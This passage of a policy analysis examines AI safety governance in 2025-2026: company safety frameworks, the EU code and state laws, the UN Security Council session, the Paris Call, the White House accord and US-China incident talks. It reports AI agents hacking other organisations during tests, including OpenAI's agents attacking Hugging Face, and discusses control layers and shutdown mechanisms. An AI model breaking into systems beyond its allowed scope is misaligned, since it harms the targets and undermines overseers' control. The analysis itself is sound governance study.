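Clauses about competitors can reinforce one another. If one developer releases a model that gives real help with cyberattacks, a second can argue that its slightly more capable model adds little to the existing danger. A third can then make the same argument by comparing its model with the second's. Each step looks small, but together they may raise the risk far above what any of the three would have accepted at the start.

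Companies can also pause without a written promise to do so. Anthropic postponed a training run in November, nine months after dropping its pledge. OpenAI restricted work with Astra in August when tests suggested that the model might have reached a critical level in OpenAI's framework. That decision is evidence that thresholds can still affect what a company does.

### What the laws took over

Laws can make it harder for a company to rewrite its promises, but only if they specify what the promises must contain. The table compares the main texts.

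| Text | What it asks of a developer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a framework; do not develop or deploy a model above its thresholds | None |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria | Fines under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Publish a framework that covers internal use as well | Up to $1 million for each violation |
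| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Delay only in the two situations above; publish risk reports | None |

The EU code is formally voluntary. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies and other groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models are powerful enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risks. The Act requires these companies to manage those risks whether or not they sign, but signing gives them a simpler way to show that they comply. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories also expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

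Most of the leading Western developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes none of the leading Chinese developers. Mistral never published the framework it promised at Seoul, but it must now submit one to a regulator if any of its models counts as a systemic risk.

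Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Meta had already published its own framework, which Stelling and colleagues rated best of the 12 at describing how a disaster might happen. So Meta evidently does not object to frameworks as such, but it may prefer one that it can interpret and revise itself.

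California's law, SB 53, leaves companies much more freedom. It requires large frontier developers to write and publish their own frameworks, and it allows fines when they violate them. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

A law of this kind gives companies a reason to promise less. A prosecutor could prove that a developer broke a promise that "outside experts will test every new model for two weeks before release", but would find it very hard to prove a breach of "we may consider outside testing where appropriate". Legislators could avoid this by setting minimum requirements for what companies must promise, as the EU code does.

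Companies can also keep their legal promises separate from their voluntary ones. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. Stelling and colleagues found it less comprehensive than Anthropic's main policy. A Californian prosecutor would presumably start with the compliance framework, so Anthropic could drop the main policy's promise to pause with little legal risk.

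New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). But the state laws may not last. In December 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws his administration considers onerous, and made some federal funding conditional on states not enforcing them, according to Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025*.

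Even so, the laws have already had some effect. According to the Institute's report, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the European and American deadlines approached, though these sometimes lacked measurable thresholds and independent audits. Legal pressure seems to have led companies to describe their safety work more than to specify when they would halt a model's development or release.

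The EU has the strongest means of changing that. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's limit for a single violation. For models that were on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

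In September 2026, a month after these powers began, the Commission's page on the code mentioned no fine or formal order, though the Commission would not necessarily announce one there. A first case would be informative because the Commission would have to decide whether a company's own judgement that a risk is acceptable is good enough.

The American government has meanwhile stopped a model without using a safety framework. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it. The department used export controls and cited national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

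## The Security Council session of September 2026 and the Paris Call

On 23 September 2026, three months after the US government made Anthropic suspend a model, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for international rules on AI. Almost seven weeks later their companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security, a voluntary declaration that France organised. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

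### What the speakers asked for

The Security Council's decisions can bind every UN member state, which gives it more power over governments than the General Assembly has. It has 15 members, and any of the five permanent ones (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto a decision. El Cronista's *UN* reports that France convened the September 2026 session and held the Council's rotating presidency that month.

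Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, spoke at the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. By the time the chief executives came, there were real incidents to discuss. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned the members that frontier models were showing capabilities nobody had anticipated (quoted in Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*).

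Sam Altman told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions about AI alone. This is a notable concession about legitimacy, since developers tend to cite their expertise to justify making these decisions. But OpenAI did not hand over any decision by saying this. To do so, it would have to name one, such as whether to begin a training run that might lead to recursive self-improvement, and accept that an outside body could refuse permission.

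Dario Amodei asked more specifically for a ban on biological weapons made with AI, a means of verification, common standards for testing models, and notification of incidents.

The ban would probably add the least. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already forbids its members to develop biological weapons by any method, and a 2004 Security Council resolution requires every state to outlaw their manufacture by terrorists and other private groups. A new ban would matter mainly if it also applied to AI models, for example by forbidding a developer to release one that gives novices substantial help with a weapon. Verification would add far more, because the Convention has no inspectors. Governments negotiated an inspection system for years, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

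Yoshua Bengio, who also addressed the Council, answered that the race results from the companies' own choices. His point applies better to some of Amodei's requests than to others. No company can search a foreign laboratory or force a rival to open its records, so verification depends on governments. But OpenAI and Anthropic did not need the Council's permission to report every serious incident promptly, or to run the same tests and publish the results side by side.

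The Council does not appear to have adopted a resolution or a statement. The Paris Call lists the earlier work it builds on, and the only Council item on that list is the meeting.

### Where the governments stood

Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, reports that Donald Trump had used his General Assembly speech a day earlier to dismiss international control of AI as a "globalist scheme". The chief executives were therefore asking for rules from a body in which their own government could veto those rules. Amodei later called for American legislation, which could bind Anthropic. This counts against the cynical reading, at least for his company, that the executives were trying to look responsible at little risk to themselves.

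China's position is harder to interpret. It signed neither the Paris Call nor the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", an appeal that 22 leaders had issued two days before the session. But China sponsors its own international organisation for AI, and it had just agreed to further talks with the United States on AI safety, so it evidently doesn't oppose all cooperation. It may be reluctant to sign texts that other governments drafted without it.

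Britain and France both wanted international action but didn't always support the same texts. Some governments in the table signed only one of the two appeals.

| Government | Call for Control, September | Paris meeting, November | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Not signed | Treasury secretary took part | Not signed |
| China | Not signed | Not among the listed participants | Not signed |
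| Britain | Not signed | Prime minister took part | Not among the first signatories |
| France | Not signed | Host | Signed |
| Canada, Finland and Norway | Signed | Leaders took part | Signed |
| Germany | Signed | Not among the listed participants | Not among the first signatories |
| European Union | Commission president signed | No official representative listed | Not among the first signatories |

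The EU's absence from Paris is odd. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that the list of participants included nobody from the EU, although it helps make the rules that European countries share. Under the AI Act's rules for frontier models, the Commission can already fine developers, but none of the six signing governments can.

### Évian and the Call for Control

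The Paris Call also builds on talks about AI between political leaders and heads of AI companies on 17 June at the G7 summit in Évian, which France chaired. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the Paris meeting as a continuation of those talks. Shortly before the summit, France and Canada had agreed to "ensure robust coordination on AI safety", according to the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2026). As chair of the G7, president of the Council and host in Paris, France was able to raise the dangers of AI with other governments three times in five months.

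Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control. According to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre said they did so in response to concerns expressed by representatives of AI companies. In that sense the companies helped to raise the matter, although governments wrote the appeal.

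It makes three demands:

- Developers should have transparent safety protocols, test models before deployment because they have to, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. Countries in every region should also have access to scientific expertise and evaluators they trust.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution to oversee frontier AI.

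Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call for Control is not binding, does not create the institution, and does not specify which capabilities would prompt that institution to act. Its organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown because they wanted a text that more governments could join. Stubb hoped eventually to include the United States and China.

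Stubb personally favours a body within the UN modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency. He left its form open so that distrust of the UN would not block the proposal, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Støre sees the G7 and G20 as more focused forums for continuing the discussions.

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks this gets the problem wrong. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that governments are losing control of the companies rather than the technology. He says a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could already enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and hold developers liable. He believes the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions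 would soon end the irresponsible behaviour.

Spielkamp is right that existing law is the faster route. But criminal laws against hacking usually require prosecutors to prove intent, which would be difficult in this case because nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. A civil claim for negligence looks more promising. Governments can also negotiate an agreement while enforcing existing laws.

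### Who signed in Paris

Around 50 people joined the meeting on 9 November, in person or by video. The leaders of eight countries besides France took part: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also attended, as did representatives of the UN and the OECD.

France signed, as did five of those eight countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway). Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan as an early supporter, but Japan is not on the list that the Canadian prime minister's office published, which Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reproduces. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models,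 so she may have had reservations about a common one.

Ten companies signed:

- OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere, which had all signed the Seoul commitments in 2024
- Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July
- Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia, which build AI models or products but are not among the leading frontier developers

Four research and civil society groups joined them: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French institute for international relations.

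*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google and Meta did not sign. The list of signatories also includes neither xAI nor any Chinese developer. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu had all signed a similar text at Seoul two and a half years earlier, so the Paris Call covers fewer of the companies that matter most. It remains open to new signatories, so this could change quickly.

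Some of the signatories also have financial ties to one another. Canada plans to invest $1.6 billion in Cohere, whose safety framework scored lowest of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues assessed. It is also putting $150 million into work on safer AI by Bengio, whose organisation is LawZero. A government that owns part of a company can still hold it to its promises, but has a reason to be lenient.

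### Common tests and a public record

Under the first commitment in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), policymakers, researchers and developers will establish "a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models". Common technical standards and testing methods would support the framework, and signatories would update them as models improve. The signatories intend to build on the work of the international network of AI institutes that ran the joint tests of agents in 2025.

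The tests will focus especially on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. Signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

A public repository could be very useful because test results are currently hard to compare. A model that solves a hacking task on 10% of its attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore report 10% and 65%, and both figures would be accurate. A standard format would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools available to the model and the computing power it could use.

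The repository's usefulness also depends on who decides which results are sensitive. Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence from METR's October assessment of the company. If developers can redact results as freely here, the repository may contain mostly reassuring results and little about the capabilities that worry people. Government institutes could reduce this problem by deciding what to withhold, but they would first need to see the full results.

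The larger gap is that, as Stanciuc reports, the signatories did not agree on any shared limits on risk. With a common framework, an official could learn that one model helps novices with a dangerous task twice as much as another, but would still have no agreed basis for calling either too dangerous to release. At Seoul, 27 countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, which is harder than agreeing on how to measure them.

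### Shutdown mechanisms and liability

The second commitment gives each group responsibilities that fit its role. Developers of advanced models promise to tell the public about their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate the systems. They also promise to strengthen internal oversight and to set up ways to interrupt the systems.

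OpenAI and Anthropic already did much of this. Both publish reports on new models and let outsiders test some of them. The promise to set up a shutdown mechanism may be less demanding than it sounds, since in July OpenAI was able to shut down a service it used for training. But OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face only after the attack had ended. A shutdown mechanism is of little use until somebody notices that it is needed, so better monitoring would probably do more good.

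The same promise may be impossible to keep for open-weight models, which Mistral releases and Hugging Face distributes. The two companies could stop offering a dangerous model for download, but they couldn't turn off copies people already had. Signatories will need either a separate rule for these models, such as stricter testing before release, or an explicit exemption.

The French presidency has given the fullest published account of the policymakers' side, summarised by ABC Color. Policymakers promise to clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders, to protect victims and give companies legal certainty.

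Liability could become the most important part of the Paris Call, because it affects a company even if no regulator is watching. If an American developer's agents, running in a French data centre, disabled a hospital's computers in Canada, the hospital would need to know which country's courts could hear the case, whether it had to prove that the developer was careless, and whether the data centre shared the blame. If the answers favoured victims, insurers might demand good safety tests before covering a developer.

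Such rules are hard to agree on, however. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for AI because it saw no prospect of agreement even within the EU. The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of their operations, has not signed the Paris Call. A Canadian hospital that won a case at home might still have to persuade an American court to enforce the judgment.

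### Warnings and whistleblowers

Under the third commitment, on information, signatories will strengthen early warnings and the notification of serious incidents, including cyberattacks and possible losses of control, and will study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments plan to open secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of reprisal.

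The Paris commitments include incident notification and common testing standards, the two of Amodei's four requests to the Council that required the least from governments and companies. Of the other two, verification appears only as an area that urgently needs results, and a new ban on biological weapons is not among the reported commitments.

A notification system needs a deadline and a definition of what counts as serious, and France has had trouble with both at home. A French cybersecurity bill would make about 15,000 organisations report incidents within 24 hours and subject the most critical ones to fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. Amendments might extend it to companies that develop AI tools. Parliament removed the bill from its agenda the day before a debate scheduled for 7 October, according to Clubic, and a month later France asked other governments to improve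 incident reporting. The EU's deadline for adopting these rules had passed almost two years before the scheduled debate.

Companies also cannot report incidents they haven't noticed. At a conference in New York two days after the Council session, experts pointed to breaches in Australia's public health system that independent researchers had found before the AI companies did. Victims and outside researchers, as well as developers, will therefore need a way to report incidents.

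Whistleblowers could help when a company knows about a danger and keeps quiet. But a confidential channel in Paris or Ottawa wouldn't stop an employer in San Francisco from dismissing an employee who used it. California can do more than the signatories to prevent this, and its law SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

### Whether the Call lacks teeth

CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, responded that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, Stanciuc reports. The group had helped lead the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign whose website, Red Lines, quotes Bengio and Stuart Russell in support of international action. CeSIA argued in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, an essay published before the Paris meeting, that companies and governments will ignore or evade voluntary principles. It wants an equivalent of the IAEA to set common red lines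 and check that developers respect them. CeSIA accepts that data centres differ from nuclear plants, but thinks some of the agency's methods would also work for AI.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, has a similar complaint. He told Global News that he did not object to anything in the declaration but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before". The Seoul commitments give his view some support, since eight of the 20 signatories never published the framework they had promised.

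Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) observes that the French presidency's announcement contains neither a timetable nor penalties. The missing timetable is harder to excuse, because penalties require a law, but signatories could have set dates themselves. The Seoul commitments had a deadline, so anyone could count the companies that missed it. Without a deadline, a signatory to the Paris Call that has done nothing by 2028 can say it is still working on the framework.

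There is still a reasonable case for starting with voluntary terms. A treaty can't bind OpenAI unless the United States joins it, but OpenAI can sign a declaration without its government's agreement. This is how three large American companies joined the Paris Call on the same day that their government declined to sign it. Voluntary terms are also quicker to agree on and easier to correct, which helps when nobody yet knows the best way to test for loss of control.

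Voluntary terms can also lead to law. *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (Journal du Net, 2026) reports an interview in which Macron said that France would promote European regulation and press the Americans, Canadians and others to do the same. He called the result "the beginning of a regulation of frontier AI". He was speaking mainly about a separate charter on protecting children, which French officials intend to inform national and European legislation. Safety frameworks developed in this way, starting as company policy and later entering the EU's code of practice and Californian law.

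That history is encouraging, but the laws came from the EU and California, which could have acted without the declarations. Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, argued at the New York conference that such rules already spread by themselves. Because training a frontier model is so expensive, he said, companies won't build one for each jurisdiction and will apply the strictest standard everywhere. He may be too optimistic, since a company can add safeguards for one market without training a new model, or keep the model out of that market. Even so, if a few large jurisdictions can change what companies do worldwide, governments have less reason to wait for everyone to agree.

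Mistral's signature suggests that the Paris Call does little to constrain the pace of AI development. Boursorama's *IA* (2026) reports that the company had refused to support Altman's and Amodei's calls for a slowdown, which it saw as a tactic to protect America's lead. Four days after the Paris meeting, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, urged EU leaders in Dublin to move faster. He and Amodei could both sign the Paris Call because it doesn't address their disagreement about pace.

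CeSIA's criticism is therefore mostly right about what the Paris Call can enforce, but it doesn't show that signing was pointless. The repository would give regulators the comparable evidence they need to set sensible limits, and a voluntary agreement is a good way to start building it. If companies have published no standardised results by the end of 2027, the decision to start without obligations will be much harder to defend.

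### Britain and the G20

Britain plans to take the matter to the G20, whose presidency it will hold in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised in his speech to the UN General Assembly to make AI central to the presidency, according to a joint British and Canadian statement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). At the Paris meeting he offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and spoke about AI's potential to treat cancer and dementia. His government wants to advance international standards while encouraging such uses.

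Britain has prepared for this mainly through bilateral agreements. Its renewed partnership with Canada covers compatible security standards, the exchange of sensitive information and coordinated tests of frontier models. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* records that on 12 November British and Norwegian ministers agreed to look for ways to make their international AI initiatives reinforce each other. Norway's prime minister had already asked for the G20 to be more involved.

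The G20 has the great advantage of including both the United States and China, along with India, Brazil and the EU. Its leaders already endorsed principles for AI in 2019. But the G20 works by consensus, so Washington or Beijing could block a text as easily as the United States could in the Security Council. A British proposal for inspections or a new international agency would probably fail.

A narrower agreement on reporting incidents has a better chance. Each government would receive warnings about attacks that might reach its own hospitals or power grid, and none would have to slow its companies down. Britain could propose a short list of events that governments must report within a day or two, such as an AI agent breaking into systems outside its test environment. The Paris signatories could start reporting this way before the G20 leaders meet, which would give Britain some evidence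 that the system works.

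## The White House accord and the talks between the United States and China

The United States and China both stayed out of the Paris Call and have been making arrangements of their own. On 29 September 2026, six days after the Security Council session, Donald Trump and six American companies signed a safety accord. Trump has also been discussing how to handle AI incidents with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Institutions in the two countries produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models that the UN panel counted for 2025, so an arrangement between the two governments could cover most frontier development without help from any other government.

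### Four layers of control

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is two pages long. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

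1. Internal controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team should check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company should assess the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

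The line about hacking is evidently a response to the year's incidents. Anthropic alone has reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests.

The accord provides for more outside checking than the 2024 Seoul commitments, but contains no capability thresholds and no promise to withhold a model that is too dangerous. Its main advantage is that Google, Meta and xAI, which stayed out of the Paris Call, signed it.

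The accord creates no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and almost like a constitution. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length, including the statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until Congress codifies them, the binding American rules on safety frameworks are state laws, which the administration is trying to restrict.

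### Auditors first, standards later

On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies to discuss how to carry out the accord. SpaceX represented Elon Musk's AI business. CNA (2026) reports the dates they set.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team, hired an outside auditor, and announced a process for putting the controls in place |
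| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 (an aim) | Had the board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check than the Paris Call, which has none. In January, anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are and see which ones answer.

Oddly, though, the auditors start a month before the standards exist. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules that somebody else wrote, while an auditor under the accord assesses whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose one developer designs a filter to stop 90% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and it stops 90%. A second developer aims for 99.9% and achieves 99%. The first would pass and the second would fail, although the first lets through ten times as many dangerous requests.

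Common minimum standards would solve this problem if they included numbers. But as Business Standard notes, the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and the phrase "minimum internal standards" leaves it unclear whether the six companies will share one set or each write their own. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings, so a board could keep an alarming report private.

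The government can still pressure a company that ignores the accord. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend a model, and other signatories will remember that. But such pressure is hard to predict, since no published rule specifies what conduct would provoke it. An administration that wants American companies to stay ahead also has a reason not to use it.

### A safety body run by developers

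Two weeks before the accord, International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast Discussed Creating a New* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were discussing an industry-wide safety body. The body could set common standards, and perhaps checkpoints that models would have to pass as they became more capable. The three companies do not appear to have founded it by early December. The accord commits its signatories to meet regularly about standards and best practices, and those meetings could become such a body or make one seem unnecessary.

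The American nuclear industry is an encouraging precedent. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. They took it seriously partly because another accident anywhere could have ruined all of them. AI developers have a similar motive, since an incident at one company can lead to regulation of the rest. However, nuclear operators also had a federal regulator that could close an unsafe plant, and AI developers have no real equivalent in the United States. Without one, the new body would need some power over its members, such as expelling them publicly, to achieve much more than the Frontier Model Forum already does.

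### Washington's case against global rules

Trump calls AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that people have to watch. His main argument is about competition. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins SI wins", which implies that the United States should not accept rules that might make it lose the lead. He is open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

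Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, says that Chinese models are dangerous and are behind the AI-based attacks people see. He argues that America's best defence is for its own laboratories to stay at the frontier. According to the accord, each company should take responsibility for developing its own technology safely and in a way that earns the public's trust.

The administration also objects to talks that might lead to global governance. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, supports dialogue but says it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Like Trump at the UN, he rejects what he calls a globalist scheme of control.

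Kratsios is right that talks can lead to demands for new institutions. The 22 leaders behind September's Call for Control asked for such institutions. Bessent's argument is weaker, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and a bigger lead over China would not have stopped them. The case against global governance also still allows narrow international rules, and the administration has proposed one to China, an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

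The United States also cooperates with groups of countries when the subject suits it. In October it joined 16 other countries in endorsing an initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI, give researchers more access to advanced computing and try new ways of funding science, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). In November it signed a declaration with nine partners, including Britain, India and Japan, on protecting AI supply chains from theft, smuggling and economic coercion. VOA (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded by criticising closed and exclusive groupings. Neither agreement would restrain American developers, which may be why the United States found them easy to support.

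### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments first agreed to hold talks on AI in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Trump and Xi revived the idea when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

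The United States and China went further during Xi's visit to Washington in September. The White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

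The fact sheet does not define "incident", as Stan points out. Suppose an American company's AI agent probes the network of a Chinese electricity company but fails to get in. China would want to know. The United States might prefer not to report it, because doing so would reveal what the agent could do and invite blame. Each government has a reason to define incidents broadly for the other side and narrowly for itself, so an agreed definition would be more useful than another general promise to communicate.

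VOA reports that by mid-November the channel was not yet operating and the two governments were still relying on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said the two governments would use the next round of talks to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump opposed global regulation at the summit, but said afterwards that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He also announced that they had agreed on joint guardrails.

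Those guardrails are hard to find in the official accounts. China's foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an agreement in principle to explore a way for the two countries to notify each other about incidents, which is weaker than what the White House had announced in September.

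Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its rules on Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and China had threatened countermeasures. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) had anticipated this kind of difficulty in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They recommend that each country send technical experts along with senior officials, and that the talks exclude export controls and focus on a modest exchange of technical practices on subjects such as cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems. Keeping this exchange separate from export controls seems sensible, because a dispute over chips may take years to settle and a method for testing agents is useful now.

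### Human involvement in military decisions

On 20 November Bessent said in a CNBC interview that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the Shenzhen talks included this agreement.

Without a text, we can't tell how much the two leaders agreed to. Bessent said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but he also said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle on its own would break the first rule, but perhaps not the second. The difference matters because the Pentagon announced plans in September to expand its use of AI and drones through an Autonomous Warfare Command.

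"Involved" is also vague, because an officer with ten seconds to approve a target recommended by a machine is involved but may have little control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. He wants researchers to work out specific scenarios in which AI errors could start or escalate a war.

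In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement was much narrower than the Shenzhen agreement, but the White House put it in writing, so later officials could quote it. The public evidence for the Shenzhen agreement is so far mainly one official's account, and the agreement could be more valuable if the two governments wrote it down.

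### What is operating

By early December the governments and companies had announced much more than they had put into practice.

| Arrangement | State of affairs in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed, with the first deadlines at the end of the month |
| Industry safety body | Reported discussions only |
| US-China dialogue | Leaders and officials have met, without publishing a work plan for AI |
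| US-China incident channel | Agreed in September, not operating in mid-November |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Described by Bessent, with no published text |

The accord has moved quickly by the standards of international agreements. If the companies meet their first deadline, they will have auditors about three months after signing. The Council of Europe's treaty, which opened for signature in September 2024, is still not in force. Six companies and one government can agree faster than dozens of states. The six include most of the leading American developers.

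This speed puts other countries at a disadvantage. If an American AI agent broke into a hospital's computers in Kenya, the channel between Washington and Beijing would not require anyone to tell the Kenyan government. Kenya also had no part in deciding what the companies' auditors should look for, although Kenyans use the same models. The two governments could reduce this problem with little effort by passing on warnings to any country whose systems are at risk.

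Verification is weak in both arrangements, but weaker between the two governments, because an auditor can at least inspect a company. Governments can count each other's missile silos by satellite, but they can't see whether a person approved a strike that software had recommended. A communication channel also fails if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary.

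The accord and the talks also depend on a few people. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem while both were in charge, but he has only two years left in office, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Jensen Huang, who signed the accord for Nvidia, resigned as its chief executive before the Shenzhen meeting. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. An incident channel with its own staff and written procedures would be a good example. The accord may last longer than the talks if auditors and board committees become routine at the companies.

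### The G20 in Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The United States, which holds the G20 presidency this year, wants the group not to create any new institutions for governing AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026). A White House official set out this position in September, just before a preparatory meeting opened in North Carolina. Three industry leaders took part in the governments' talks there about whether to govern AI. Sam Altman and Jensen Huang attended in person and Elon Musk by video. Canada said it would argue for more attention to public trust and safety.

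The G20 can't forbid anyone to create an institution, but governments may cite its language when they set domestic policy. If the leaders accept the American wording, Britain will find it harder to propose a new institution when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Governments could still report incidents to one another without a new institution.

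## Arguments for and against dividing the roles

In most of the cases so far, companies chose the research, while governments and international organisations tried to agree on norms. The argument for keeping it that way has three premises:

1. Frontier developers have the knowledge and the means to direct frontier research.
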